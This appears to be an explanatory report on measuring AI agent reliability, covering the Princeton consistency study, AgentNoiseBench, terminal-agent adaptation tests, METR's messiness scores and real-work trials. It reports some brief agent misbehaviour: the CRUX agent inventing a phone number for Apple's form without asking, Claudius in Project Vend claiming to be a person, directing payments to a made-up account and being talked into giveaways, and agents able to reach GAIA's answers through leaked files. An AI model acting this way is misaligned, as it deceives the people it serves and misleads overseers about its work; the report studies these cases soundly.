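| 80% on every change | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 4 on average |
| 95% on 80 changes (76 right), 20% on 20 changes (4 right) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 16 |
| 60% and 50% on the same two groups | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 16 |
| 100% on every change | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 4 on average |

The agent that states 60% and 50% is badly calibrated, but staff can still use its stated confidence to find 16 of the 20 errors. Its Brier score is nevertheless lower than that of the agent that always states 80%. Staff can't use a constant 80% to choose what to check, but they can use it to estimate how many errors to expect.

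### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where good average performance is not enough. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The researchers found four concerns that recur across these fields and divided them into twelve measures. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, an essay about the study, that the team settled the list before running any experiments so that its expectation of slow progress would not influence the choice.

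| Dimension | Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory, by distribution | Runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Trajectory, by sequence | Runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls vary little |
| Robustness | Faults | The success rate holds up when tools fail |
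| | Environment | It holds up when data formats and tool names change |
| | Prompt | It holds up when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual results |
| Safety | Compliance | Few runs break a rule |
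| | Harm severity | The violations that do occur are mild |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where the Brier score alone measures predictability. Safety is scored separately because, in an average, good scores elsewhere could hide a rare catastrophe. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity.

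The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, with one scaffold for each benchmark. Agents attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero where the model allowed it. Even then, some variation remains because of hardware rounding and changes in server load.

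Some further runs used five rewordings of each task, which GPT-4o wrote with the typos and abbreviations of ordinary users. Others included injected tool errors or changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the records for rule violations and judged their severity.

An agent's own rating is often the only measure of confidence an outside company can get, since model providers rarely expose their models' internal probabilities. The study asks for this rating after the task, so it tests whether an agent can tell that it has failed. The airline would want a warning before the agent charges the card, and the study doesn't measure how well agents can give one.

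While preparing the final version, the researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file they could open or from copies of the benchmark online. File names revealed which benchmark the agent was running. The team fixed these problems and other faults in the scaffold, including one that had made every task with an Excel file fail.

### Consistency between runs

Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose much less. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. On the tracker, outcome consistency averaged over both benchmarks ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The essay's lower range, 30% to 75%, comes from the preprint's faulty formula.

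Agents tended to use a similar mix of actions each time but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in the mix and 0.53 for consistency in the order, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Costs also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA's harder questions, where Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room to vary because they can solve a task in more ways.

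Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gives an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The tracker's newest entry is from May 2026, so it doesn't cover the current generation of models.

The τ-bench results may also rest on fewer runs than the paper describes. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a success rate of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs for each of the 26 tasks. Five runs per task would make 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. If there were three runs per task, the model's outcome consistency of 0.829 means that it got the same result every time on 21 tasks and mixed results on five. Correcting for the small number of runs then lowers the consistency score to about 0.74.

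### What the agents' confidence was worth

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has clearly improved in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. On τ-bench, most agents were badly overconfident. For most agents, excluding the least confident runs raised the success rate no more than excluding runs at random. On GAIA, only Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

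Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* allow a comparison of older and newer models from two companies:

| Model | Benchmark | Success rate | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
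| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 |

An agent that states 100% confidence every time gets a calibration score equal to its success rate, as in the last row of the airline's table. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes very close to doing this on both benchmarks, and its discrimination is little better than chance. Its calibration score is higher than its predecessor's because it succeeds more often. There is no sign that it judges its own work better, and on GAIA it seems to do so worse. GPT-5.5's calibration score, by contrast, is well above its success rate on both benchmarks. Its discrimination on τ-bench is also better than GPT-5.2's, though this comparison is uncertain because GPT-5.5 failed only about 16 of its τ-bench runs.

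This weakens the essay's claim that the researchers designed their measures so that accuracy gains don't automatically raise reliability. The Brier score makes up a third of overall reliability, and for an agent that is always certain, it equals the success rate. Some of the modest progress in the overall score is therefore progress in accuracy.

### Robustness and safety

Most agents coped well with tool errors and changed formats, and many scored close to 1 on both. Each robustness score is the agent's success rate under disturbance divided by its normal success rate, so it doesn't show how good the agent was to begin with. The fault test was also mild. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in their outline of the code, the software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only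 about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

Rewording prompts caused more trouble, although the newest models handle it better. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 for prompt robustness on GAIA, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88. Rabanser and colleagues found larger drops on GAIA than on τ-bench. They suggest this is because an airline request leads to a narrow set of valid tool calls however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a research question can send an agent on an entirely different web search.

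Recent models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but some of the tracker's figures look worse. They weight a violation 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 on τ-bench implies an average weight of 0.6, which is above medium. That average is based on few cases, since 94% of its runs broke no rule. The verdicts also depend on GPT-4o, and the researchers list using a language model as judge among the study's limitations.

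### Whether reliability needs separate measurement

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in whether anyone can predict their failures. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent and could correctly state 100% confidence. But they argue that making agents more capable is not enough, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones.

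The argument from capability is strongest at high success rates, because outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is the average success rate. At 80% success, consistency can lie anywhere between 0.36 and 1, so a company learns a good deal by measuring it. At 99%, it must be at least 0.96, so measuring it adds little, though the remaining errors may still be too many. The essay argues that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stops mattering, and it expresses doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that. At an airline with 1,000 changes a day, those rates would mean between one error a day and one every 100 days.

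An agent can be less reliable if a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It could be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working on its own. They recommend that organisations set minimum consistency and safety scores for moving an agent from a trial to live use.

It is harder to say how far reliability lags behind accuracy. The authors concede in the essay that reliability may still be improving quickly, and that extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect the trend to stay linear, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The two scales are also difficult to compare. Claude 3 Haiku fails four runs in five on τ-bench but has an overall reliability of 0.70, so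 a perfect agent would score only 0.30 higher.

Another objection is that variation can be good. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may get around an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight or drop any measure that doesn't suit them, and suggest dropping trajectory consistency where flexibility is valuable. An airline may not mind whether its agent looks up the customer or the flight first, although a varying order makes the records harder to audit. But it should be concerned if the agent approves a refund in three runs and denies the same refund in two, because customers in identical circumstances would be treated differently.

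A more serious problem is that the evidence is narrow. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and another scaffold could give a different reliability profile. The researchers acknowledge both points and plan to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They add that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest success rate. GPT-5.5's consistency also differed greatly between the two benchmarks, which is a reason not to assume that either figure applies to other kinds of work.

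Some evidence from other tasks supports this. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5, the share of tasks a model completes in all five runs, for 18 models on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5 did best at 52%, and the next group of GPT and Claude models scored in the high 40s. Toloka sells data to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that agents need improvement. Even under Toloka's most generous scoring method, GPT-5.5 reached only about 60%, which suggests that many of the tasks were too hard for it and that inconsistency explains a smaller part of the shortfall.

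Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say that they can't calculate this for agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or which requests and conditions to expect. GPT-5.5's overall score of 0.89 on τ-bench therefore shouldn't be read as a probability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence for the exact system in use. They would count an agent as successful when it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. They also want companies to retest the affected parts after any change to the model, prompt, tools or policy. An airline that rewrites its refund rules would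 have to repeat its refund tests, even if it kept the same model.

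## What happens when tools fail, interfaces change or requests are unclear?

An agent can encounter noise in the user's request, the results its tools return, the interfaces of those tools, and the state of the world, which may change during the run. Some disturbances come with an error message or another obvious sign, while others look normal. The table gives examples for the invented airline.

| Where the noise enters | With a warning | Without a warning |
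|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer mentions "my Denver flight", but she has two | The customer gives the wrong date, and a flight exists on that date |
| Tool result | The flight search times out | The search returns a fare stored that morning, which has since gone up |
| Interface | The booking tool rejects a call because a field has a new name | The price field used to include tax and no longer does |
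| State of the world | The booking tool reports that the seat has just sold | The airline moves the flight three hours earlier after the agent has read the schedule |

After a timeout, the agent has no result, so it can try again, wait, use another tool or pass the customer to staff. An outdated fare looks like a normal result, so the agent has no reason to do any of these. Suppose the agent quotes a stored fare difference of $60, the customer agrees, and the booking tool charges her the current difference of $95. The agent can catch the error by comparing the confirmation with its quote. If it doesn't, the customer may not find out until she sees her card statement.

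### How a noise test works

To measure robustness to noise, testers compare runs that differ only in the noise. The airline could build such a test in four steps:

1. Testers choose tasks with a known right answer and run the agent on each one several times. One task is the customer who wants to fly home from Denver on Friday for at most $100 extra.
2. They add a disturbance that leaves the right answer unchanged. For example, the flight search returns only half of its results, with a marker that there are more. The one-stop flight is in the other half.
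3. They confirm that the task is still solvable by having a person or a strong agent complete it. If the tool had no way of returning the other half, every agent would fail.
4. They run the agent on the altered tasks as many times as on the originals, since its results vary even without noise.

As in the Princeton study, the usual summary is the robustness ratio:

robustness ratio = success rate with noise / success rate without noise

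Rabanser and colleagues cap it at 1, so an agent that happens to do better with noise gets no extra credit.

The ratio can make a weak agent look good. An agent whose task completion rate falls from 80% to 60% with noise has a ratio of 0.75, while one whose rate falls from 20% to 18% has a ratio of 0.90. But the first agent completes more than three times as many tasks with noise as the second.

### AgentNoiseBench

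*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested about two dozen models with noise in either the user's messages or the tool results. The researchers, from the Chinese company Meituan and two universities, chose types of noise that were common and harmful in logs of conversations between users and agents. User noise consists of ambiguity, contradiction, redundant detail, changes of topic and questions that probe the agent's limits.

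There are also five kinds of tool noise, which the paper illustrates with a passenger who asks how many suitcases she may bring. The scores below are for GPT-5.2 on retail tasks.

| Tool noise | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | An economy booking with one bag | 73.2% |
| Failure | A "service unavailable" error | 34.8% |
| Incomplete result | The cabin class is missing | 40.8% |
| Wrong facts | A first-class booking with three bags | 49.9% |
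| Misleading content | A note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags free | 54.5% |
| Redundant content | Time stamps and log numbers | 66.7% |

The paper also breaks down its airline results, but those figures appear to contain a copying error. Each of the 16 models has the same score for misleading tool results as for ambiguous requests, apart from one difference of 0.1 points.

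A language model wrote the disturbances. Wang and colleagues repeatedly revised its instructions to lower the success rate of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, as far as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then used the same instructions for every model tested. The tests covered 500 search questions and a quarter of the tasks in both τ²-bench and VitaBench, which includes food delivery and in-store services. Each model attempted every task four times.

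Noise reduced success rates by an average of 20.8% relative to the rates without it. On τ²-bench, tool noise lowered success rates much more than user noise did. The average success rate across the models was 64% without noise, 56% with user noise and 42% with tool noise, which gives ratios of 0.89 and 0.66. On VitaBench, the two kinds of noise had similar effects, with ratios of 0.81 for user noise and 0.77 for tool noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often use its knowledge of language to infer what a muddled request means, but can't infer what a database contains that way.

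Most models' performance also dropped more when the noise came in the middle of a run than near the start or end. The researchers argue that an agent is still cautious early on and has few choices left near the end. In between, they argue, it acts more decisively on what it has gathered and is more likely to treat a bad result as reliable.

Some of the paper's other conclusions are less secure. It reports that ambiguous requests do only limited harm, yet in its retail results they do more harm than any other kind of user noise. It also finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, are less robust in most scenarios. But on τ²-bench, six of the eight models tested both with and without reasoning kept a larger share of their success under tool noise with reasoning. And although the researchers tuned the noise against o3, it kept the largest share of any model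 under tool noise on τ²-bench, 0.81. Either o3 is unusually robust or the tuning had little effect.

The wrong facts are a harder problem because an agent that receives a record of a first-class booking with three bags has no reason to doubt it. The example also doesn't show where the agent could have found the correct number. If checking the booking again would reveal the mistake, the test measures whether the agent checks its facts. But if there is no second source, even a perfect agent would give the wrong answer.

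### When the usual method stops working

A method that has always worked for an agent can fail when its environment changes. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. For example, an agent may assume that it can save files in a certain folder. If the folder has become read-only, the agent has to discover this, restore its access or find another way, and still finish the task. The researchers altered the computer before each run without telling the agent.

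They built the tests with a largely automatic method called AGNI. GPT-5.5 attempted each task several times. If it succeeded at least once, a model searched its runs for assumptions that the instructions had not stated. The software then changed the environment so that one of these assumptions was false. The researchers kept an altered task only if the original solution now failed, an adapted solution worked and GPT-5.5 could solve it at least once without cheating. They selected 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections, and seven models attempted each version five times. These are the results for the easiest collection:

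| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 0.66 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 0.37 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 0.49 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 0.37 |

In the other two collections, the average success rate fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. The falls are large partly because the researchers kept only changes that broke the original solution. The results therefore show how much a broken assumption lowers an agent's success rate, but not how often assumptions break. The selection also favours GPT-5.5, because it had already solved every task that was altered.

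An agent's score on the original tasks poorly predicted how well it adapted to altered versions. GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the originals but twelve points lower on the altered versions.

Singh and colleagues measure adaptation by subtracting one success rate from the other, which can rank agents differently from taking the ratio. In the hardest collection, GPT-OSS-120B lost 14.7 points and GPT-5.4-mini lost 29.3, so GPT-OSS-120B looks about twice as robust by subtraction. GPT-5.4-mini looks more robust by ratio, because it kept 61% of its successes, while GPT-OSS-120B started at only 28.0% and kept less than half of that.

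The agents usually noticed that something was wrong. A model based on GPT-5.5 read the records of each run and judged how far the agent got in dealing with the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Agents that adapted poorly gave up sooner and were more likely to repeat a command that had just failed.

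When the instructions described the change but not how to deal with it, the models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. This fits the finding about diagnosis, because the agent no longer had to work out the cause. It also suggests a simple precaution for the airline, which can tell its agent when it renames a field in the booking tool, though this won't help when an outside supplier makes changes without notice.

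More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 peaked at medium effort and then declined.

### Training agents in noisy environments

Developers usually train agents in clean environments, so an obvious remedy is to train them with noise. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tried this on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using reinforcement learning. Training began without noise. Whenever a model's success rate with one kind of noise came within five percentage points of its rate without it, the software made that noise harder and increased its frequency, up to half the attempts.

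The results for Qwen3-32B on airline tasks show the effect:

| Training | Without noise | With noise | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 31.5% | 0.83 |
| Without noise | 46.5% | 39.0% | 0.84 |
| With noise | 49.5% | 46.0% | 0.93 |

Ordinary training raised both success rates but left the ratio almost unchanged. Training with noise raised the ratio and slightly improved performance on clean tasks. In noisy retail tasks, the smaller model also made fewer tool calls, 11.4 per run instead of 13.9.

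Training worked best when it mixed clean and noisy attempts. On food-delivery tasks with noise, Qwen3-8B succeeded 16.0% of the time after training without noise and 21.5% after training with the full method. When the researchers added noise to every training attempt, it succeeded only 13.3% of the time, and it also did worse on tasks without noise.

These gains may be larger than an airline would see, because the models trained on nearly the same kinds of noise that appeared in the test, AgentNoiseBench, which several of the same researchers had created. Training on truncated results should help an agent handle them, but it may not help with kinds of faults that were absent from training.

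Singh and colleagues report a similar improvement for terminal agents. After training on ordinary tasks, Qwen3-8B completed 56.9% of original tasks but only 11.1% of altered ones. When half of the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, it completed 59.8% of original tasks and 29.5% of altered ones. Training it to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised its success on altered tasks to 37.9%. The benefit carried over only weakly to a harder collection, where training with altered tasks raised success on altered tasks from 2.7% to 5.0%. Neither paper trained a leading model this way, so the size of the benefit for such models is unknown.

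### Why Princeton's injected faults did so little damage

AgentNoiseBench seems to conflict with the Princeton study of reliability, in which most agents had a robustness ratio close to 1 when tools failed. With AgentNoiseBench's tool noise, GPT-5.2 kept 75% of its success rate on τ²-bench, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept about 54%. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and the same two Gemini 2.5 models.

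The faults also differed between Princeton's tests and AgentNoiseBench. About 90% of Princeton's were timeouts, server errors, refusals because of too many requests, or lost connections, all of which give a clear warning. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty results. Only AgentNoiseBench included plausible but wrong values. But outright failures were the most damaging kind of tool noise in AgentNoiseBench, so the different results can't be explained entirely by agents handling visible faults better than hidden ones.

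A more likely cause is that few faults reached the agent in the Princeton test. Princeton's software retried failed calls automatically, so only about 2% of calls returned a fault. In Chen and colleagues' retail tests without noise, an agent made about seven tool calls per run. At that rate, about one run in seven would contain a fault that retrying had not fixed. Even if every such run failed, the robustness ratio would still be about 0.86, so the Princeton test could hardly have produced a low score on short tasks.

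The tasks and scoring may also have contributed. Princeton used airline tasks and research questions, while AgentNoiseBench's τ²-bench results include retail, where failures were especially harmful. Wang and colleagues also describe a stricter rule for success:

success = (every step is valid) × (the final outcome is correct)

Each term is 0 or 1, so an agent that makes a mistake because of a bad result and then recovers scores 0. Princeton's measure would count that run as a success. If the published AgentNoiseBench scores use the stricter rule, part of the drop comes from runs in which the agent recovered.

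The two results are therefore compatible. Princeton's shows that agents cope with brief faults when software repeats the failed calls, and AgentNoiseBench's shows that they do badly when disturbances reach them. A direct test would run the same models on the same tasks under Princeton's faults, with and without automatic retries. Replacing the error messages with plausible wrong values would show how much it helps agents to be told that a call failed.

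The airline can also retry failed calls automatically, but this is only safe for some tools. Repeating a flight search does no harm. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, repeating the call may charge the customer twice, unless the payment tool recognises the duplicate.

### METR's messiness scores

Researchers can study difficult conditions by adding noise to a tidy task or by comparing tasks that are already messy to different degrees. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, takes the second approach. It gives a task one point for each of 16 properties it has that the researchers expected to make real work harder for agents. These properties include a novel situation, a limited resource and the need to coordinate with others in real time.

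METR's tasks averaged 3.2 points for messiness and none scored above 8, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After they allowed for how long a task takes a person, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained. This relationship can't simply continue beyond the tested range, because going from 3.2 points to between 9 and 15 would imply a fall of 47 to 96 percentage points, and many agents' success rates would be too low to fall that far.

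Agents improved at about the same pace on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, points out, however, that no model exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half of the tasks that take people at least a minute. Both observations are consistent with the data. The trend is more useful for forecasting, but a company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs current success rates, and the 2025 figures are too old for that.

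*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* (2026) analysed how four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, performed on METR's tasks. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent can easily check its work and recover from mistakes. Almost none of these properties clearly predicted which tasks were harder or easier for the models than task length would suggest. The exception was whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, which was barely significant on one of three measures. The author suspects that limits of the method and the narrow set of tasks hid real effects. The analysis did not reuse the 16 original properties, so it doesn't show whether messiness still matters as much as it did in 2025.

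METR's comparison also can't isolate the effect of noise, because messy tasks differ from tidy ones in many ways. Novelty, for example, makes a task harder even when every tool works and every instruction is clear.

### How closely artificial noise resembles the real kind

AgentNoiseBench takes its types of noise from real logs, but the researchers tuned the wording to disrupt agents as much as possible. A 34% loss of success under tool noise therefore doesn't estimate how much success an airline's agent would lose in an ordinary week. That depends on how often each disturbance occurs, which the airline has to measure for itself.

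The artificial user noise may be too mild. In the paper's example of a contradictory request, a customer politely explains that she may be allowed "either one or three suitcases" and asks the agent to confirm. She is expressing uncertainty, not contradicting herself. The real participant who typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" gave an agent much less information. Simulated users also tend to volunteer information, which makes a confusing request easier to clarify.

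Real faults often come in clusters. Suppose the airline's flight search fails on 2% of calls. If the failures are random, a second attempt will nearly always work. But one 29-minute outage a day also causes about 2% of calls to fail if customers write at a steady rate, and retrying a few seconds later won't help. Princeton's software draws each fault independently, so it simulates random failures but not outages. Wang and colleagues list intermittent failures as future work, along with combinations such as a vague request followed by a slow and incomplete tool result.

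The largest gap in these tests concerns changes in the world during a run. Singh and colleagues change the environment before the agent starts, and Wang and colleagues change the messages it receives. METR notes that its environments mostly stay the same unless the agent acts on them. None of these tests reproduces the case where another passenger buys the last seat while the customer is deciding.

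An airline could make its tests more realistic by saving the faulty tool results it encounters and replaying them to each new version of its agent. This would preserve the way real faults cluster and combine, which randomly generated faults miss. Replaying customers' messages works less well, because the recording contains no answer to a question that the earlier agent never asked.

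## What do trials on real work show that benchmarks miss?

Even a test with realistic noise uses tasks whose right answers the testers already know, but real work often has no answer key. A client decides whether a report is good enough, a shop makes or loses money, and a mistake may come to light weeks later. Researchers have used several study designs to evaluate agents on real work, and each supports different conclusions. The table shows what the invented airline could learn from each one.

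| Design | What the airline could learn | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Close study of one long task | Whether the agent can rebook a stranded tour group at all, and how it goes about it | How often it would succeed |
| Months of live business | What problems real customers cause and what they cost | Which change to the agent improved matters |
| Paid projects judged by people | What share of the finished work a client would accept | How the agent would do on other kinds of work |
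| Randomised trial | Whether staff work faster with the agent than without it | Whether the result holds for the next model |
| Count of outcomes on delegated work | How often the agent finishes the requests that staff give it | Whether a rising rate comes from a better agent or easier requests |

### An iPhone app, from first draft to App Store

Kapoor and colleagues advocate open-world evaluations, which are close studies of agents doing long tasks. These usually involve live users and services, and work that would take a person days or weeks. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and researchers draw their conclusions more from the agent's records than from a score. A study doesn't need all of these features. Anthropic's C compiler experiment qualifies even though its agents worked in a closed environment. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, resembles an open-world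 evaluation when experts review the results by hand, but is closer to an ordinary benchmark when a language model grades them.

Kapoor and colleagues set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first, CRUX #1, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers kept the app simple because earlier work had shown that agents can write code. They wanted to know whether an agent could handle the rest of the job, which includes obtaining signing certificates, preparing screenshots, putting a privacy policy online, completing compliance forms and answering Apple's reviewers.

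The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can operate a web browser and keep working for days. It had a virtual Mac with very broad permissions, an email account, an Apple developer account and an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. The team also did two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. The researchers told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. The agent succeeded if the app appeared in the store.

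The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times. Four of these interventions were unavoidable because Apple blocks software from answering sensitive prompts such as two-factor authentication, a person had to approve the release, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. The avoidable one came when the agent couldn't find login details it already had. After a team member suggested reusing them, the agent found a stored key that let it keep checking the review without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues see this as a failure to keep track of information over a long task, since the agent could clearly use the key.

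The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The team had set the agent to wake every five minutes, while OpenClaw's default is thirty. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, delegated the checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the higher rate would have cost $8,400. A test that ended at submission would not have shown the cost of waiting or how the agent reduced it.

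Apple's form also had a field for a phone number. The agent made up a plausible number from those reserved for fiction instead of asking the team for one. Nobody noticed until the researchers read the logs. Apple approved the app even though it had defects, including a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with obvious formatting errors.

The run met the researchers' criterion for success and showed that an agent could get a simple app through Apple's process with very little help. This was useful for Apple to know because a spammer could spread the set-up cost over many apps, and the researchers told the company four weeks before publishing. The run did not test how the agent would respond to a rejection, because the reviewers raised no substantive objections.

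### A shop with real customers and real money

A business has to deal with the same customers for months, whereas an app submission is over in days. In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending business, and the two companies wanted to see how the results carried over to a physical one. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat, while Andon Labs employees filled the shelves.

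Claudius lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discount codes to people who talked it into them. When an employee pointed out that 99% of the customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius said it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a while it also claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

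Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Weekly losses became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote.

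The sales figures don't isolate the effect of the procedure, because the model, tools and instructions all changed during the experiment, with no clear break between phases. Customers had also begun to tire of pushing for discounts, which would have helped the shop with or without the procedure.

Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, partly to make it less generous. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, so anyone tracking only discounts would have thought the manager was working well. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits and approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused. Anthropic notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

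Some failures were ones a test designer would be unlikely to think of. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Claudius offered another employee a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Kapoor and colleagues recount that Wall Street Journal reporters, whom Anthropic had invited to test the system, talked the agent into giving away stock.

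Real customers also learn from past conversations and from each other. A simulated customer in τ-bench starts every conversation afresh, while Anthropic's employees had months to find out what worked on Claudius and tell their colleagues. An airline's passengers could likewise share a phrase that gets refunds.

The agents still needed a lot of help from people, both to deliver goods and to resolve trouble with customers, so the shop's profits don't show what an unattended agent would earn. Andon Labs has since begun a third phase, in which an agent called Luna has a three-year lease on an ordinary shop and the job of hiring staff and running it at a profit.

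### Success rates on paid and delegated work

Unlike the app and the shop, the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) provides a success rate. It tests agents on real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

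A human judge can accept a good solution that isn't in any answer key, and can reject technically complete work that no client would want. But the score counts all rejected work alike, so it doesn't show whether a freelancer could have fixed the other 59% of Fable 5.2's projects in ten minutes or would have had to start again. The sixteenfold rise in 13 months is a reason to check the date of any claim about what agents can't do, including claims based on the early Claudius's failures.

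OpenAI has measured success on work that its own researchers chose to hand over. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's November estimates of how often agents finished without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

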